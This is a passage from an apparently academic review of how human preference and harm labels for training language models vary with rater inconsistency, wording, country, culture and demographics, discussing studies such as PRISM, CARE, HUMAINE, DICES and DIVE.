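Everything so far assumes that a label records a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels don't, and that researchers should check for this before deciding how to combine labels. They draw on decades of survey research showing that respondents often answer questions on which they have no opinion, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

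Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases where one person had given the same reply, from the same model and to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart out of 100. They found 44, with an average gap of 35 points, and sorted them into four categories:

| Category | Meaning | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference and answers because the task requires it | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
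| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misreads the reply or the task | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater has a real view that is still forming | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

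The shares are weak evidence about labels in general, because the search picked out only inconsistent cases. The researchers also inferred the categories from the content. They classified all 18 inconsistencies over greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain them. Some of the cases may not involve the passage of time. After the first turn, PRISM showed two replies from the same model together, and if these were identical, a rater may have scored one higher just to choose between them.

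It is unclear how common such inconsistency is. The main text reports large gaps in 136 of 683 near-duplicate pairs (20%), while an appendix reports them in 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) at the same similarity threshold. The larger set may include different replies to the same prompt, since PRISM's 8,011 conversations, with up to four opening replies each, would yield up to 48,000 such pairs. If it does, many of the gaps show only that raters thought one reply was better than another.

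The second test looked at wording. In *PluriHarms*, Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts they judged equivalent, such as two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two harm scores differed by more than 30 points, and one person gave the reactor prompts 100 and 0. For four other pairs, where one prompt seemed clearly worse, raters scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of cases. This is good evidence that wording strongly affects some judgements, though it rests on seven pairs and one researcher's view of what counts as equivalent. The raters also scored the harm of prompts, a different task from choosing between replies.

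In the paper's most prominent finding, removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by 13 points. The researchers compared how much each rater's scores varied among prompts on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied in random sets of that rater's scores. They then split the raters at the median of this measure, repeatedly drew five at a time, and took the majority verdict on whether each prompt scored above 50.

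The headline flip rate and the 13-point difference probably both overstate the effect of filtering. According to the appendix, keeping only the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and keeping only the less consistent half flipped it on 11. These add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine the two. The 13 points are the gap between the halves, so dropping one half would move the overall mean by only about 6.5. The researchers also don't report how many verdicts would flip after removing a random half, which might be a substantial number because so many prompts are borderline.

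The measure of inconsistency is also a problem because prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in severity. A careful rater who distinguishes a mild privacy question from a dangerous one would look less consistent than someone who marks every privacy question as harmful. This could help explain why the "consistent" raters gave higher harm scores.

### When groups answer different questions

Raters can be consistent and still interpret the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. If these interpretations vary by group, the measurement is non-invariant, meaning that the same question measures different things in different groups. Asking raters to repeat their judgements won't reveal this, because consistent raters will give the same answers again.

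Another paper with the same main title, *Position* (2025), explains the idea in statistical terms. Psychologists often treat an answer as a baseline, plus the underlying trait multiplied by a weight, plus noise. If only the baseline differs between groups, one group gives higher scores at every level of the trait. If the weight differs, answers track the trait more closely in one group than in the other, and even comparing changes in scores between groups becomes misleading.

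*Rating the Raters* (2026) describes differential rater functioning, a family of tests for such problems. The tests estimate each rater's overall severity, then check whether it changes for particular items or groups. If religious raters are two points stricter about everything, they may be using the scale differently. If they are stricter only about replies to bereaved people, either their tastes differ or they interpret the question differently in that setting, and the tests can't distinguish these explanations.

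Asking narrower questions can help explain why raters disagree. Researchers could ask all raters which condolence message is more comforting, which is more suitable for an office, and which is more helpful. If religious and secular raters agree on the first two questions but disagree on the third, they probably weigh comfort and suitability differently when they judge helpfulness. Ghafouri and colleagues would see this as a flaw in the question and fix it with clearer instructions, but if the raters represent the public, the difference is worth recording.

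### Unstable labels and what to do with them

An unstable choice can still be informative. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, had ten people repeat 75 comparisons after three days. They made the same choice 68% of the time. This rose to 74% when they had originally called one reply "much better" and fell to 59% when they had called it "slightly better". If all the comparisons were alike and there were no ties, people who pick their favourite 80% of the time would repeat their choice 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An 80/20 preference is a strong signal, and the Bradley–Terry model is designed for choices that vary this way. Ghafouri and colleagues accept such variation in constructed preferences, but not in non-attitudes or in choices that follow irrelevant features such as wording.

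How consistently people repeat their ratings also depends on the question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale, and they repeated their exact score in 16 to 19 of 24 cases. Similarity may be easier to judge consistently than which of two replies they would prefer to receive.

The best evidence that unstable labels carry signal comes from PRISM. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of its raters back after two years to compare four models without knowing which was which. The raters were still not fully consistent, and ranked their highest-scored model first only 69% of the time. Yet they preferred a model trained on the pooled PRISM labels to the model it started from, choosing it after the first reply in 28.5% of trials, against 22.0% for the original. Training on pure noise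 couldn't have produced that improvement. However, much of the advantage disappeared after adjusting for the length of the replies, and training had also made the model more flattering. The labels therefore captured something raters reliably reward, though they wouldn't necessarily endorse it on reflection.

Noise is a more serious problem when researchers compare groups. Imagine that secular and religious raters both prefer the shorter of two messages 80% of the time, but religious raters answer 40% of questions at random, perhaps because they are reading in a second language. Their observed preference falls to 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50%, or 68%. A researcher would see a 12-point difference between the groups even though their tastes are the same. If both groups answered 40% of questions at random, the noise would shrink any real difference between them by 40%.

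Filtering out inconsistent raters can change the makeup of the rater pool. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency in *PluriHarms*, so filtering there would probably not have removed any one group. With 97 raters in that analysis, they couldn't rule out small effects. But the raters who passed the filter rated prompts as considerably more harmful than those who didn't. A company that filtered this way would unintentionally end up with a stricter pool.

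Filtering individuals is also imprecise. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, and estimate that 5% repetition would add $250 to a $5,000 project. But with 20 repeats, someone whose true consistency is 68% could easily score from about 50% to 90%, so a strict cutoff would remove many people by chance. The same repeats are much more useful when pooled by group. Fifty raters with 20 repeats each would provide 1,000 repeated judgements, enough to check whether one group's labels are noisier than another's and to account for the difference without removing anyone.

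## Differences between countries and cultures

People in different countries may judge the same reply differently. Their values may differ, for example on abortion or religion in public life, and so may their manners. In some countries, mentioning God in a condolence message is a routine courtesy that even a rater who isn't religious might prefer, while in others it is a statement of faith. Raters also know things about their own country that outsiders don't, and many speak a variety of English in which a word that sounds odd in London sounds normal or educated.

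The right remedy depends on the cause. A company whose model gets Japanese funeral customs wrong needs raters who know those customs, and they may live outside Japan, for example in Brazil. If users complain that the model's English sounds stilted, hiring those raters won't help. Comparisons between countries seldom isolate the cause, because people in different countries also tend to write in different languages and ask about different things.

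### The PRISM conversations

PRISM is the public dataset with the broadest coverage of countries and cultures. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* reports that its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. Between 22 November and 22 December 2023, they filled in a survey about themselves, and 1,396 then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The researchers asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something that people in their community disagree on. Participants received no guidelines on what makes a good reply, so their scores reflect their own standards more than commercial labels usually do.

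Besides the 600 places for Britain and the United States, PRISM included 33 separate country studies, with quotas to give each world region similar numbers. The sample still skews white, Western and educated, and everyone had to work in English. A Mexican who speaks good English and takes online surveys is probably less typical of Mexico than a British participant is of Britain. This may make countries look more alike in the data than they are.

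Survey participants mostly agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They disagreed more about how important it was for a model to align with their values, where the average was 54 and the standard deviation 26. People therefore disagree about whether a model should share their values, as well as about what those values are.

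The researchers used software to group opening prompts by meaning into 22 topics, which covered 70% of the prompts. They estimated how the chance of raising each topic varied with a person's gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth, while holding the type of conversation constant. About 11% of the estimates were significant at a threshold that 1% would pass by chance alone. Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region. Older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people, and Black participants asked less about climate change than white participants.

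Such differences could affect a model trained on the pooled data. Americans would supply more than their share of the labels on abortion, so their preferences would count for more on that subject than on others. But the groups' interests overlapped a great deal. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. People's preferences still differed when they asked the same question, although they weren't necessarily scoring the same replies.

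### How the sample changes the winner

The researchers ranked the 21 models by how often each outscored the others in the first round of a conversation. The ranking varied by region. Google's PaLM 2 came second overall but sixth among Americans. The smallest Llama 2 model fell from seventh overall to fourteenth in Asia, and Mistral 7B, a small French model, rose from fourteenth to seventh in Africa.

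Some of these swings may be due to chance. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 people at random from the whole pool, the top ten models came out fairly close together, and the results varied a lot from draw to draw. Only about 900 participants were recruited outside Britain and the United States, across several regions, so most regional groups can't have been much larger than 100.

Topic is another possible explanation. The researchers balanced the three types of conversation but couldn't make people in different regions ask the same questions. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations and worse in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Topic may also help explain why GPT models did worse in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, a public website where volunteers compare anonymous models, often on programming tasks.

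Longer replies and those that ended with a question also scored higher, and refusals scored much lower. Together, the features the researchers tested explained only 6% of the variation in scores. They had told the models to keep replies to 50 words, partly so that length wouldn't dominate people's choices. The limit made the comparison fairer, but it left little room for elaborate courtesy or a long, indirect answer, where one might expect differences in manners to show.

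The researchers also simulated what happens when a small panel chooses one model for everybody. They drew panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the representative American sample, picked the model with the highest average score in each panel, and measured how well it suited different groups in the population. Other panels consisted of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over. They repeated this with the British sample.

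Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that suited the population poorly. For example, if 70% of a population prefers the secular condolence message, a panel of 10 has about a 5% chance of favouring the religious one and a 10% chance of a tie. Both chances are negligible in a panel of 100.

Drawing the panel from one group tended to leave everyone else worse off. In the American data, compared with mixed panels, panels of 100 white people chose models that suited the whole population slightly better but non-white people worse. A company that checked only the average would have missed this loss. No model came close to pleasing everyone. In the American sample, even the most popular model's reply had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite of the four on screen, compared with 25% if people had picked at random.

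The simulation never had a panel from one country choose for people in another. The same problem could easily arise in that case, but PRISM's regional rankings are too noisy to estimate the size of the loss from.

### Do neutral conversations pass on national opinions?

Kirk and colleagues trained a model on PRISM's pooled labels, some of which were inconsistent. We can't tell from this model whether labels from different countries would produce different models.

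Other researchers tested this with PRISM's unguided conversations, leaving out those about values and controversies. They built about 600 preference pairs for each of four countries: the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on each country's pairs. They gave each copy questions from international opinion surveys and measured how closely its answers matched the spread of answers in each country, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

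All four copies scored about 0.74 against American and British opinion, and 0.70 to 0.72 against Chilean and Mexican opinion. The American and British copies matched their own country's opinion about 0.02 better than they matched the average of the other three countries, and the Chilean and Mexican copies matched theirs worse. None of these gaps was statistically reliable, and they would have appeared even if training had had no effect, because every copy was closer to American and British opinion. Comparing different copies on the same country's opinions is more informative. The British copy matched Chilean opinion 0.0024 better than the Chilean copy did.

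The copies differed slightly in style. The American one used more colons and the British one more question marks. But only three of the 22 features the researchers measured differed reliably, and about one would do so by chance. A classifier identified which copy had written a text 53% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

This is decent evidence against a large effect in a small model trained on a few hundred pairs, but weak evidence about commercial models, which are far larger and learn from far more labels. The researchers also counted a gap of as little as two points out of 100 as a preference, so many of the pairs may have carried little information about the raters' tastes.

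### Local knowledge

Local knowledge is easier to study than values because many questions about it have a right answer. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) presents 3,490 culturally specific questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, with about 31,700 judged responses. The questions cover topics such as local foods and places, opinions about them, social norms, common sense, and language, including proverbs and slang. Nine models answered each question, and native speakers scored from 1 to 10 how well each answer fitted their culture's expectations.

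Earlier research had mostly looked at finished models. Guo and colleagues cite Ryan and colleagues (2024), who studied how alignment affects global representation, as evidence that models still favour Western answers after preference training. Studies of finished models can show a Western lean but can't easily trace it to the raters, because the developers have already fixed the prompts, instructions and raters, whereas Guo and colleagues could choose the preference data themselves.

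They turned the best and worst answers to each question into a preference pair and trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o graded the models' answers to 150 held-out questions per culture from 1 to 10 against a human reference. Its grades had a correlation of 0.93 with those of native speakers. The table shows the results for Chinese questions. UltraFeedback is a generic synthetic dataset that others had translated from English, and HelpSteer3 is NVIDIA's human-labelled dataset.

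| Model | Before training | After UltraFeedback | After HelpSteer3 | After CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 6.49 | 6.38 | 6.13 | 6.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.29 | 7.55 | 7.00 | 7.61 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.78 | 4.16 | 3.28 | 4.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.53 | 3.31 | 3.69 | 3.61 |

CARE usually did best, but it differs from UltraFeedback in several ways. CARE has native raters, questions about culture, and text that is mostly not translated from English, while UltraFeedback has none of these. HelpSteer3 is a better comparison because its multilingual raters were fluent in the language of the prompt, and more of them lived in China than anywhere else. CARE still beat it in seven of the eight Chinese and Japanese comparisons. This suggests that much of CARE's advantage came from its questions and instructions, and less from where its raters grew up.

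CARE's advantage over larger datasets is also inconsistent. Guo and colleagues say that CARE beat generic datasets 3 to 17 times as large. If each question produced one pair, that size ratio holds for Arabic and Japanese, but the generic Chinese datasets were at most about a third larger than CARE. In Arabic, Llama did as well with UltraFeedback (3.88) as with CARE (3.87).

Another of their experiments better isolates the effect of topic. They trained Llama on equal numbers of pairs about local cultures, foreign cultures or both. Adding pairs about the local culture to those about foreign ones raised the score from 4.69 to 4.87 on Chinese questions and from 2.98 to 3.50 on Arab ones. The same native speakers labeled all the pairs, so the gains came from what the questions were about.

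Only people from the relevant culture scored each of CARE's answers, so the dataset can't show how outsiders' labels would differ. A straightforward test would be to have outsiders score the same answers and train a second model on their labels.

CARE helps show when a native rater is likely to be useful. Native speakers immediately knew the answers to 87% to 100% of the questions about social norms and common sense. The best web pages Google found for these questions scored 3 out of 10 or less, so native raters can supply knowledge that is hard to look up. But Japanese speakers immediately knew only 17% of the answers about specific cultural things and 23% about language. On those questions, a careful foreigner with a search engine might do as well.

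CARE also had few raters, with two Chinese, two Arabic and five Japanese speakers doing most of the scoring. When additional native speakers scored a sample of the answers, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.84 and 0.92, far above what Ali and colleagues found within demographic groups. High agreement makes sense for questions such as what people in Japan usually do at a wedding, but it doesn't mean that Japanese people share the same tastes. Two raters are also too few to represent the whole Arab world.

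Preference labels also can't supply much knowledge that a model lacks. Mistral's score on specific Chinese cultural things fell from 3.03 to 2.43 after training on CARE. But further training on ordinary Japanese text raised Llama's average on Japanese questions from 2.63 to 5.69, and CARE then added only 0.3 points. This fits the mathematics of RLHF and DPO, in which labels reweight the replies a model can already produce. For a company whose model knows little about Japan, more Japanese text is probably a better investment than more Japanese raters.

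### A national collection in French

Some governments now collect preference data in their own language. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website where visitors enter a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for one. By 7 February 2026, the site had gathered over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, and about 89% of the data was in French. French makes up only 1.5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, an open collection of chatbot conversations.

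The site collects no demographic information and requires no account. A vote in French could come from a student in Dakar or a pensioner in Belgium, and the data doesn't distinguish them. The votes can therefore show which replies French-speaking visitors prefer, but not whether those preferences differ by country or age.

Comparing these votes with those on an English-language site wouldn't isolate the effect of language either. Schools and universities use compar:IA heavily, and science and education account for 32% of its prompt categories. Termignon and colleagues also suspect that the site's publicity encourages questions about France. If compar:IA's users rank models differently from Chatbot Arena's, the cause could be language, nationality, age or the use of the site for schoolwork.

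The site is expanding to other European languages. It could remove the differences in topic by showing Danish and French visitors translations of the same replies. Zhang and colleagues surveyed people in five countries, but mainly to study the range of available replies.

### "Delve" and the raters' English

The best-known claim about raters' countries is about ChatGPT's use of the word "delve", which suddenly became common in scientific writing after ChatGPT appeared. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, found that "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024. In April 2024, the journalist Alex Hern suggested in *The Guardian* that "delve" is common in Nigerian business English and that African workers had passed it on to ChatGPT while training it.

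Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, checked the Nigerian explanation against a large collection of online news. "Delve into" was most frequent in several Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigeria and Ghana weren't near the top. This counts against the explanation, although news isn't business correspondence. If the national figures include articles from 2023 onwards, they may also partly reflect where journalists use ChatGPT.

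The finding does not rule out an influence from Asian English. The InstructGPT pool, for example, included several Filipino and Bangladeshi raters. Juzek and Ward looked for such an influence in the International Corpus of English and found no variety in which the overused words were especially common. But most varieties in that corpus have only about a million words. In ordinary text "delve" appears once or twice per million words, so the corpus is too small to reveal even a fairly large difference.

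Ugwuanyi quotes a similar guess about manners from a 2024 post by Rohit Aggarwal, an American professor, who wondered whether ChatGPT's overly polite emails reflect the elaborate greetings of its Nigerian raters. The post contains no data. Raters' own manners also may not affect their labels. Ugwuanyi cites interviews with data workers in India, Kenya, Nigeria and elsewhere who felt constrained by strict quality rules built on Western norms.

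Juzek and Ward also tested whether raters like the overused words. In their 2024 experiment, 201 people in India compared pairs of scientific abstracts, one with such words and one without. The participants slightly preferred the abstracts without them, but the difference wasn't significant. They reliably disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they had learned to associate it with ChatGPT. Some abstracts may also have been clumsy because the researchers forced the model to include particular words.

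Juzek and Ward (2025) improved the design in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before preference training and one from after it, continue thousands of abstracts, and identified the words that the later version used more. The later version then wrote 500 variants of each of 50 other abstracts. From these variants, they chose 30 pairs of similar length, in which one variant had many of these words and the other had few. They excluded variants with the most notorious words, such as "delve".

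One study recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. After excluding almost half for inattention and similar problems, it had 4,039 choices between abstracts. Raters picked the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward's explanation is plausible because training can amplify a small preference. A 52.4% preference corresponds to a score difference of about 0.10, and with β = 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the favoured version by about 2.6. But the explanation fits "nuanced" poorly. The use of that word had grown most between the two versions of Llama, yet raters chose the abstract with more favoured words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced".

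The 52.4% figure is also less certain than it looks. The main significance test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although they came from about 210 people judging 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a mixed-effects model, but they tested whether the preference rate differs from zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 49% to 55%. Because this interval includes 50%, the result suggests a preference for these words but doesn't establish one.

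Even a firm result wouldn't show an effect of country, because nobody from Britain or the United States judged the same pairs. Juzek and Ward do not settle on a cause. Their raters were 30 years old on average, and most of the overused words were already spreading before ChatGPT, so the raters may have had young people's taste in words. Raters who skim unfamiliar text may also take impressive vocabulary as a sign of quality, wherever they live. Hern's explanation also included workers who wrote example answers for the model to imitate. Their vocabulary could have reached ChatGPT without any preference labels, and neither experiment tests this.

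In a direct test, raters in several countries, matched for age and education, would judge the same pairs of outputs. To distinguish a 52.4% preference in one country from no preference in another, researchers would need about 6,800 independent judgements from each country.

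## Differences by age, gender, ethnicity and politics

Comparing groups within a country avoids some problems of comparing countries, because everyone can judge text in the same language. In HUMAINE, the largest study of this kind, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 language models.

### Which models each group prefers

Petrova and colleagues recruited people from the United States and Britain in 22 groups. Each country had three age groups and four ethnic groups, plus groups for political affiliation, three in the United States and five in Britain. Participants sent at least three messages to a pair of unnamed models, then picked an overall winner or declared a tie. They also compared the models on four narrower qualities, such as communication style. About 70% of the conversations were requests for information, and health was the most common subject.

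Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won overall, but the order of the models varied from group to group. Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups. Gemini's rank improved with age, and it came first among older people in both countries.

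Older people also declared more ties. The share of ties rose from 9.7% in the youngest age group to 12.5% in the oldest, and from 32% to 39% on the question of how well the models had done the task. Petrova and colleagues suggest that younger people have clearer expectations of what a model should be able to do. Older people may also have asked questions that both models answered equally well.

A single pooled ranking hides such differences. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* with votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which they split by the language of the prompt. The best choice on the pooled votes was Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, although it did noticeably worse in some languages. When they instead maximised the result for the worst-served language group, they got a mixture of four models. A developer who trains one model can't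 offer such a mixture and has to decide whose preferences count.

### How much of a rank shift is noise?

Ranks can exaggerate small differences. A typical HUMAINE group made about 2,200 comparisons. Each of the 28 models appeared in roughly 160 of them, so its win rate within the group has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Petrova and colleagues say that many of the lower-ranked models are statistically indistinguishable, and an error of 4 points can easily change the order of models that close.

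If eight models were equally good and chance alone determined their order, two independent rankings would differ by an average of about 2.6 places per model ((n² − 1)/(3n) for n models). That is close to the shift Petrova and colleagues found across age groups. Their statistical model shrinks uncertain group differences, so chance probably contributed less than 2.6 places to the published figure, but they don't report how much.

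Chance is unlikely to explain why the ranks shifted twice as much with age as with ethnicity. The groups were of similar size, so noise should have moved the ranks by similar amounts for both traits. Magistral's decline with age also appeared in both countries. However, the statistical model estimates separately how much opinion varies by age, ethnicity and politics, and it shrinks differences less for traits with more estimated variation. The figures for age may therefore contain more noise.

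A permutation test that shuffled the participants' ages could show how much of the difference between age groups is due to chance. Petrova and colleagues don't report one, but they have released their data, so others could run it. Until someone does, it is reasonable to believe that age matters more than ethnicity or politics for these conversations, and to be much less confident about any one model's rank in a particular group.

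An outside check would also be useful because all three authors work for Prolific, which sells access to research participants. Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* presents HUMAINE as a resource for AI labs and model creators, and the company stands to gain if developers conclude that they need demographically balanced samples.

### Judgements of harm

HUMAINE did not group people by gender. Much of the evidence on gender comes from judgements of harm, where researchers have studied group differences for longest. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) set out to compare groups of raters when most such projects had only three to five raters per conversation. They used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. For the 350 conversations in DICES-350, they recruited 123 American raters and later removed 19 for poor work. Another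 173 raters in the United States and India shared a separate set of 990 conversations.

In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. According to *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. Because the groups were so small, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 7 to 60 percentage points, and the researchers picked the example because it was striking. Across the whole dataset, Aroyo and colleagues concluded that some demographic traits affect safety judgements more than others.

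DIVE applies a similar design to images. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited 637 people in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. Each person saw about 50 of 1,000 prompts paired with model-generated images, and rated on a five-point scale how harmful they found each pair and how harmful they thought other people would find it.

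The table shows the probability that a rater from the first group gives a higher score than one from the second, where 0.5 means no difference.

| Comparison | Harmful to me | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Women and men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Generation Z and Generation X | 0.503 | 0.502 |

Ethnicity mattered most here and age had almost no effect, whereas in HUMAINE age mattered most and ethnicity least. A company therefore can't assume that balancing its raters on the same demographic trait will work for every task.

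Even the largest of these differences is modest, but some combinations of traits show larger ones. Rastogi and colleagues compared raters' agreement within their own group with their agreement with outsiders, using the same ratio that Prabhakaran and colleagues applied to DICES. The ratio was 1.04 for Generation Z raters as a whole and 1.39 for Black Generation Z raters. The result for Black Generation Z raters remained significant after a correction for testing many groups.

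Small average differences can also change the verdict on borderline images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated the panels of five that companies often use, drawing each panel either from one group or from everyone else. They then counted the images that the group's panel would usually flag and the other panel would usually pass. Of the 450 images chosen for possible bias, there were 24 to 28 such images (about 6%) for each of the South Asian, Latino and Black groups. The true number may be lower, because only about six raters from each ethnic group saw a given image. Repeated draws of five therefore mostly picked the same people, and one unusual rater could decide the outcome.

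### Why harm may divide groups more than helpfulness

A rater's background probably matters more when the content concerns people like them. A joke about lynching threatens some readers and not others, while a clear explanation of how to renew a passport is useful to almost anyone. The DIVE results fit this explanation. The gap between Black and white raters was more than twice as large when they reported their own reaction as when they predicted other people's, so the groups seem to have a similar idea of what offends people in general. The PRISM survey also fits, since its participants largely agreed that two aspects of helpfulness, accuracy and fluency, matter.

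The choice of material could also produce the pattern. Rastogi and colleagues favoured images on which earlier raters had disagreed, and people in the DICES conversations were trying to provoke unsafe responses. HUMAINE's participants chose their own topics, and their conversations seldom raised a question of safety. When asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, they chose a tie 65% of the time. Political and ethnic groups might have disagreed more if Petrova and colleagues had supplied disputed topics.

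The two kinds of study also report different quantities. A shift of 1.3 places in a ranking can't be compared directly with a probability of 0.57, so these studies don't establish whether the differences over harm are larger, or by how much. A fair test would have the same people judge both the helpfulness and the harm of the same ordinary replies.

### From group averages to individuals

Even when groups reliably differ, knowing a rater's group may do little to help predict that rater's preferences. Inferring an individual's views from their group's average is known as the ecological fallacy.

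Suppose ten people score the religious condolence message out of 10. The five younger raters give it 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the five older ones give it 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The older raters like the message more on average, with a mean score of 5 compared with 4. The variance of all ten scores is 2.25, of which 0.25 comes from the gap between the groups and 2 comes from differences within them, so age explains 11% of the variance. Knowing a rater's age would reduce the typical error in guessing their score from 1.5 points to 1.4. In 10 of the 25 possible pairings of a younger rater with an older one, the younger rater likes the message at least as much.

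The real differences are smaller than in this example. Counting ties as half, an older rater in the example gives a higher harm score than a younger one with probability 0.68. The largest gap in DIVE, between Black and white raters, corresponds to a probability of 0.57. If harm scores follow a bell curve and the two groups are equal in size, this means that being Black or white explains about 1.5% of the variance in scores. That is consistent with the 2.3% that Li and colleagues found for 13 rater traits together in *PluriHarms*.

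Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether demographic information helps predict how individuals label toxic comments. They started with a model that learned each rater's habits. Adding components for the rater's demographic groups didn't significantly improve its predictions.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment, and trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating. One version of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary number identifying the rater, or both.

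When the model was tested on new texts but familiar raters, demographic details improved its predictions a little. Each rater's identifying number improved them much more, and adding demographic details to that number made no substantial difference. When the raters were also new, demographic details gave almost no benefit. If the model had learned how older women, for example, tend to rate emails, those details should have improved its predictions for older women who were not in its training data.

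The small improvement was concentrated among raters whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the data, so their profile identified them individually. For raters who shared a profile with many others, the details brought no consistent gain.

This is strong evidence that four standard demographic traits are a poor guide to an individual's ratings, at least among the American raters in these datasets. Background may still matter, since the four traits did not include religion or politics, and Orlikowski and colleagues note that race has clearer effects when researchers select texts about race. They also cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographic details helped more than identifying numbers did. But a developer who wants to know what a particular user likes would usually learn more from a few of that user's own ratings than from their age and gender.

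### Asking a model to judge as a member of a group

Recruiting raters from many groups is expensive, so some researchers use a language model to simulate their ratings. For instance, they ask the model to score a text as a Black woman would. Several papers from 2026 test how well this works.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open-weight models with human raters on politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. For each text, it measured how closely a model's probabilities over a five-point scale matched the distribution of ratings from a demographic group. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a drop of 0.01 is equivalent to moving 4% of the model's probability one point further from the group's ratings. Without demographic instructions, the models generally matched white and college-educated raters best.

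Naming a group improved the match for every group in models not yet trained to follow instructions. In instruction-tuned models, the kind people normally use, it had almost no effect on average because gains and losses cancelled out. The match improved slightly for white raters and men. It got worse for women and Asian raters, and fell most for Black raters, by 0.033. On offensiveness, the match fell by 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087 for Black women. The drop for Black women is equivalent to moving about 35% of the ratings one step in the wrong direction.

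The models seem to have exaggerated real differences between groups and introduced others. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found the comments 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, but naming the group raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women differed from the average by only 0.003, but naming them raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Asian raters found emails slightly less polite than average, but naming them raised the models' politeness ratings. Larger models matched people's ratings better overall but were no better at rating as a named group would.

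The comparison is weakened by having only about six ratings per text, so a group's "spread" of opinion on one text could be a single person's score. The researchers checked that uneven numbers of raters didn't produce their main results, and averaging over thousands of texts removes much of the noise. But the data can't show whether a model captured the range of opinion on a particular text.

*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested prompts that gave up to nine of a rater's traits to five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The models' agreement with human raters was usually highest with one to three traits, or with none, and lower with all nine. For toxicity, giving Mistral 7B the rater's politics and whether they were LGBTQ raised the weighted kappa from 0.276 to 0.323. For politeness, four of the five models did best with no demographic information,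 and mentioning race lowered Llama's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252.

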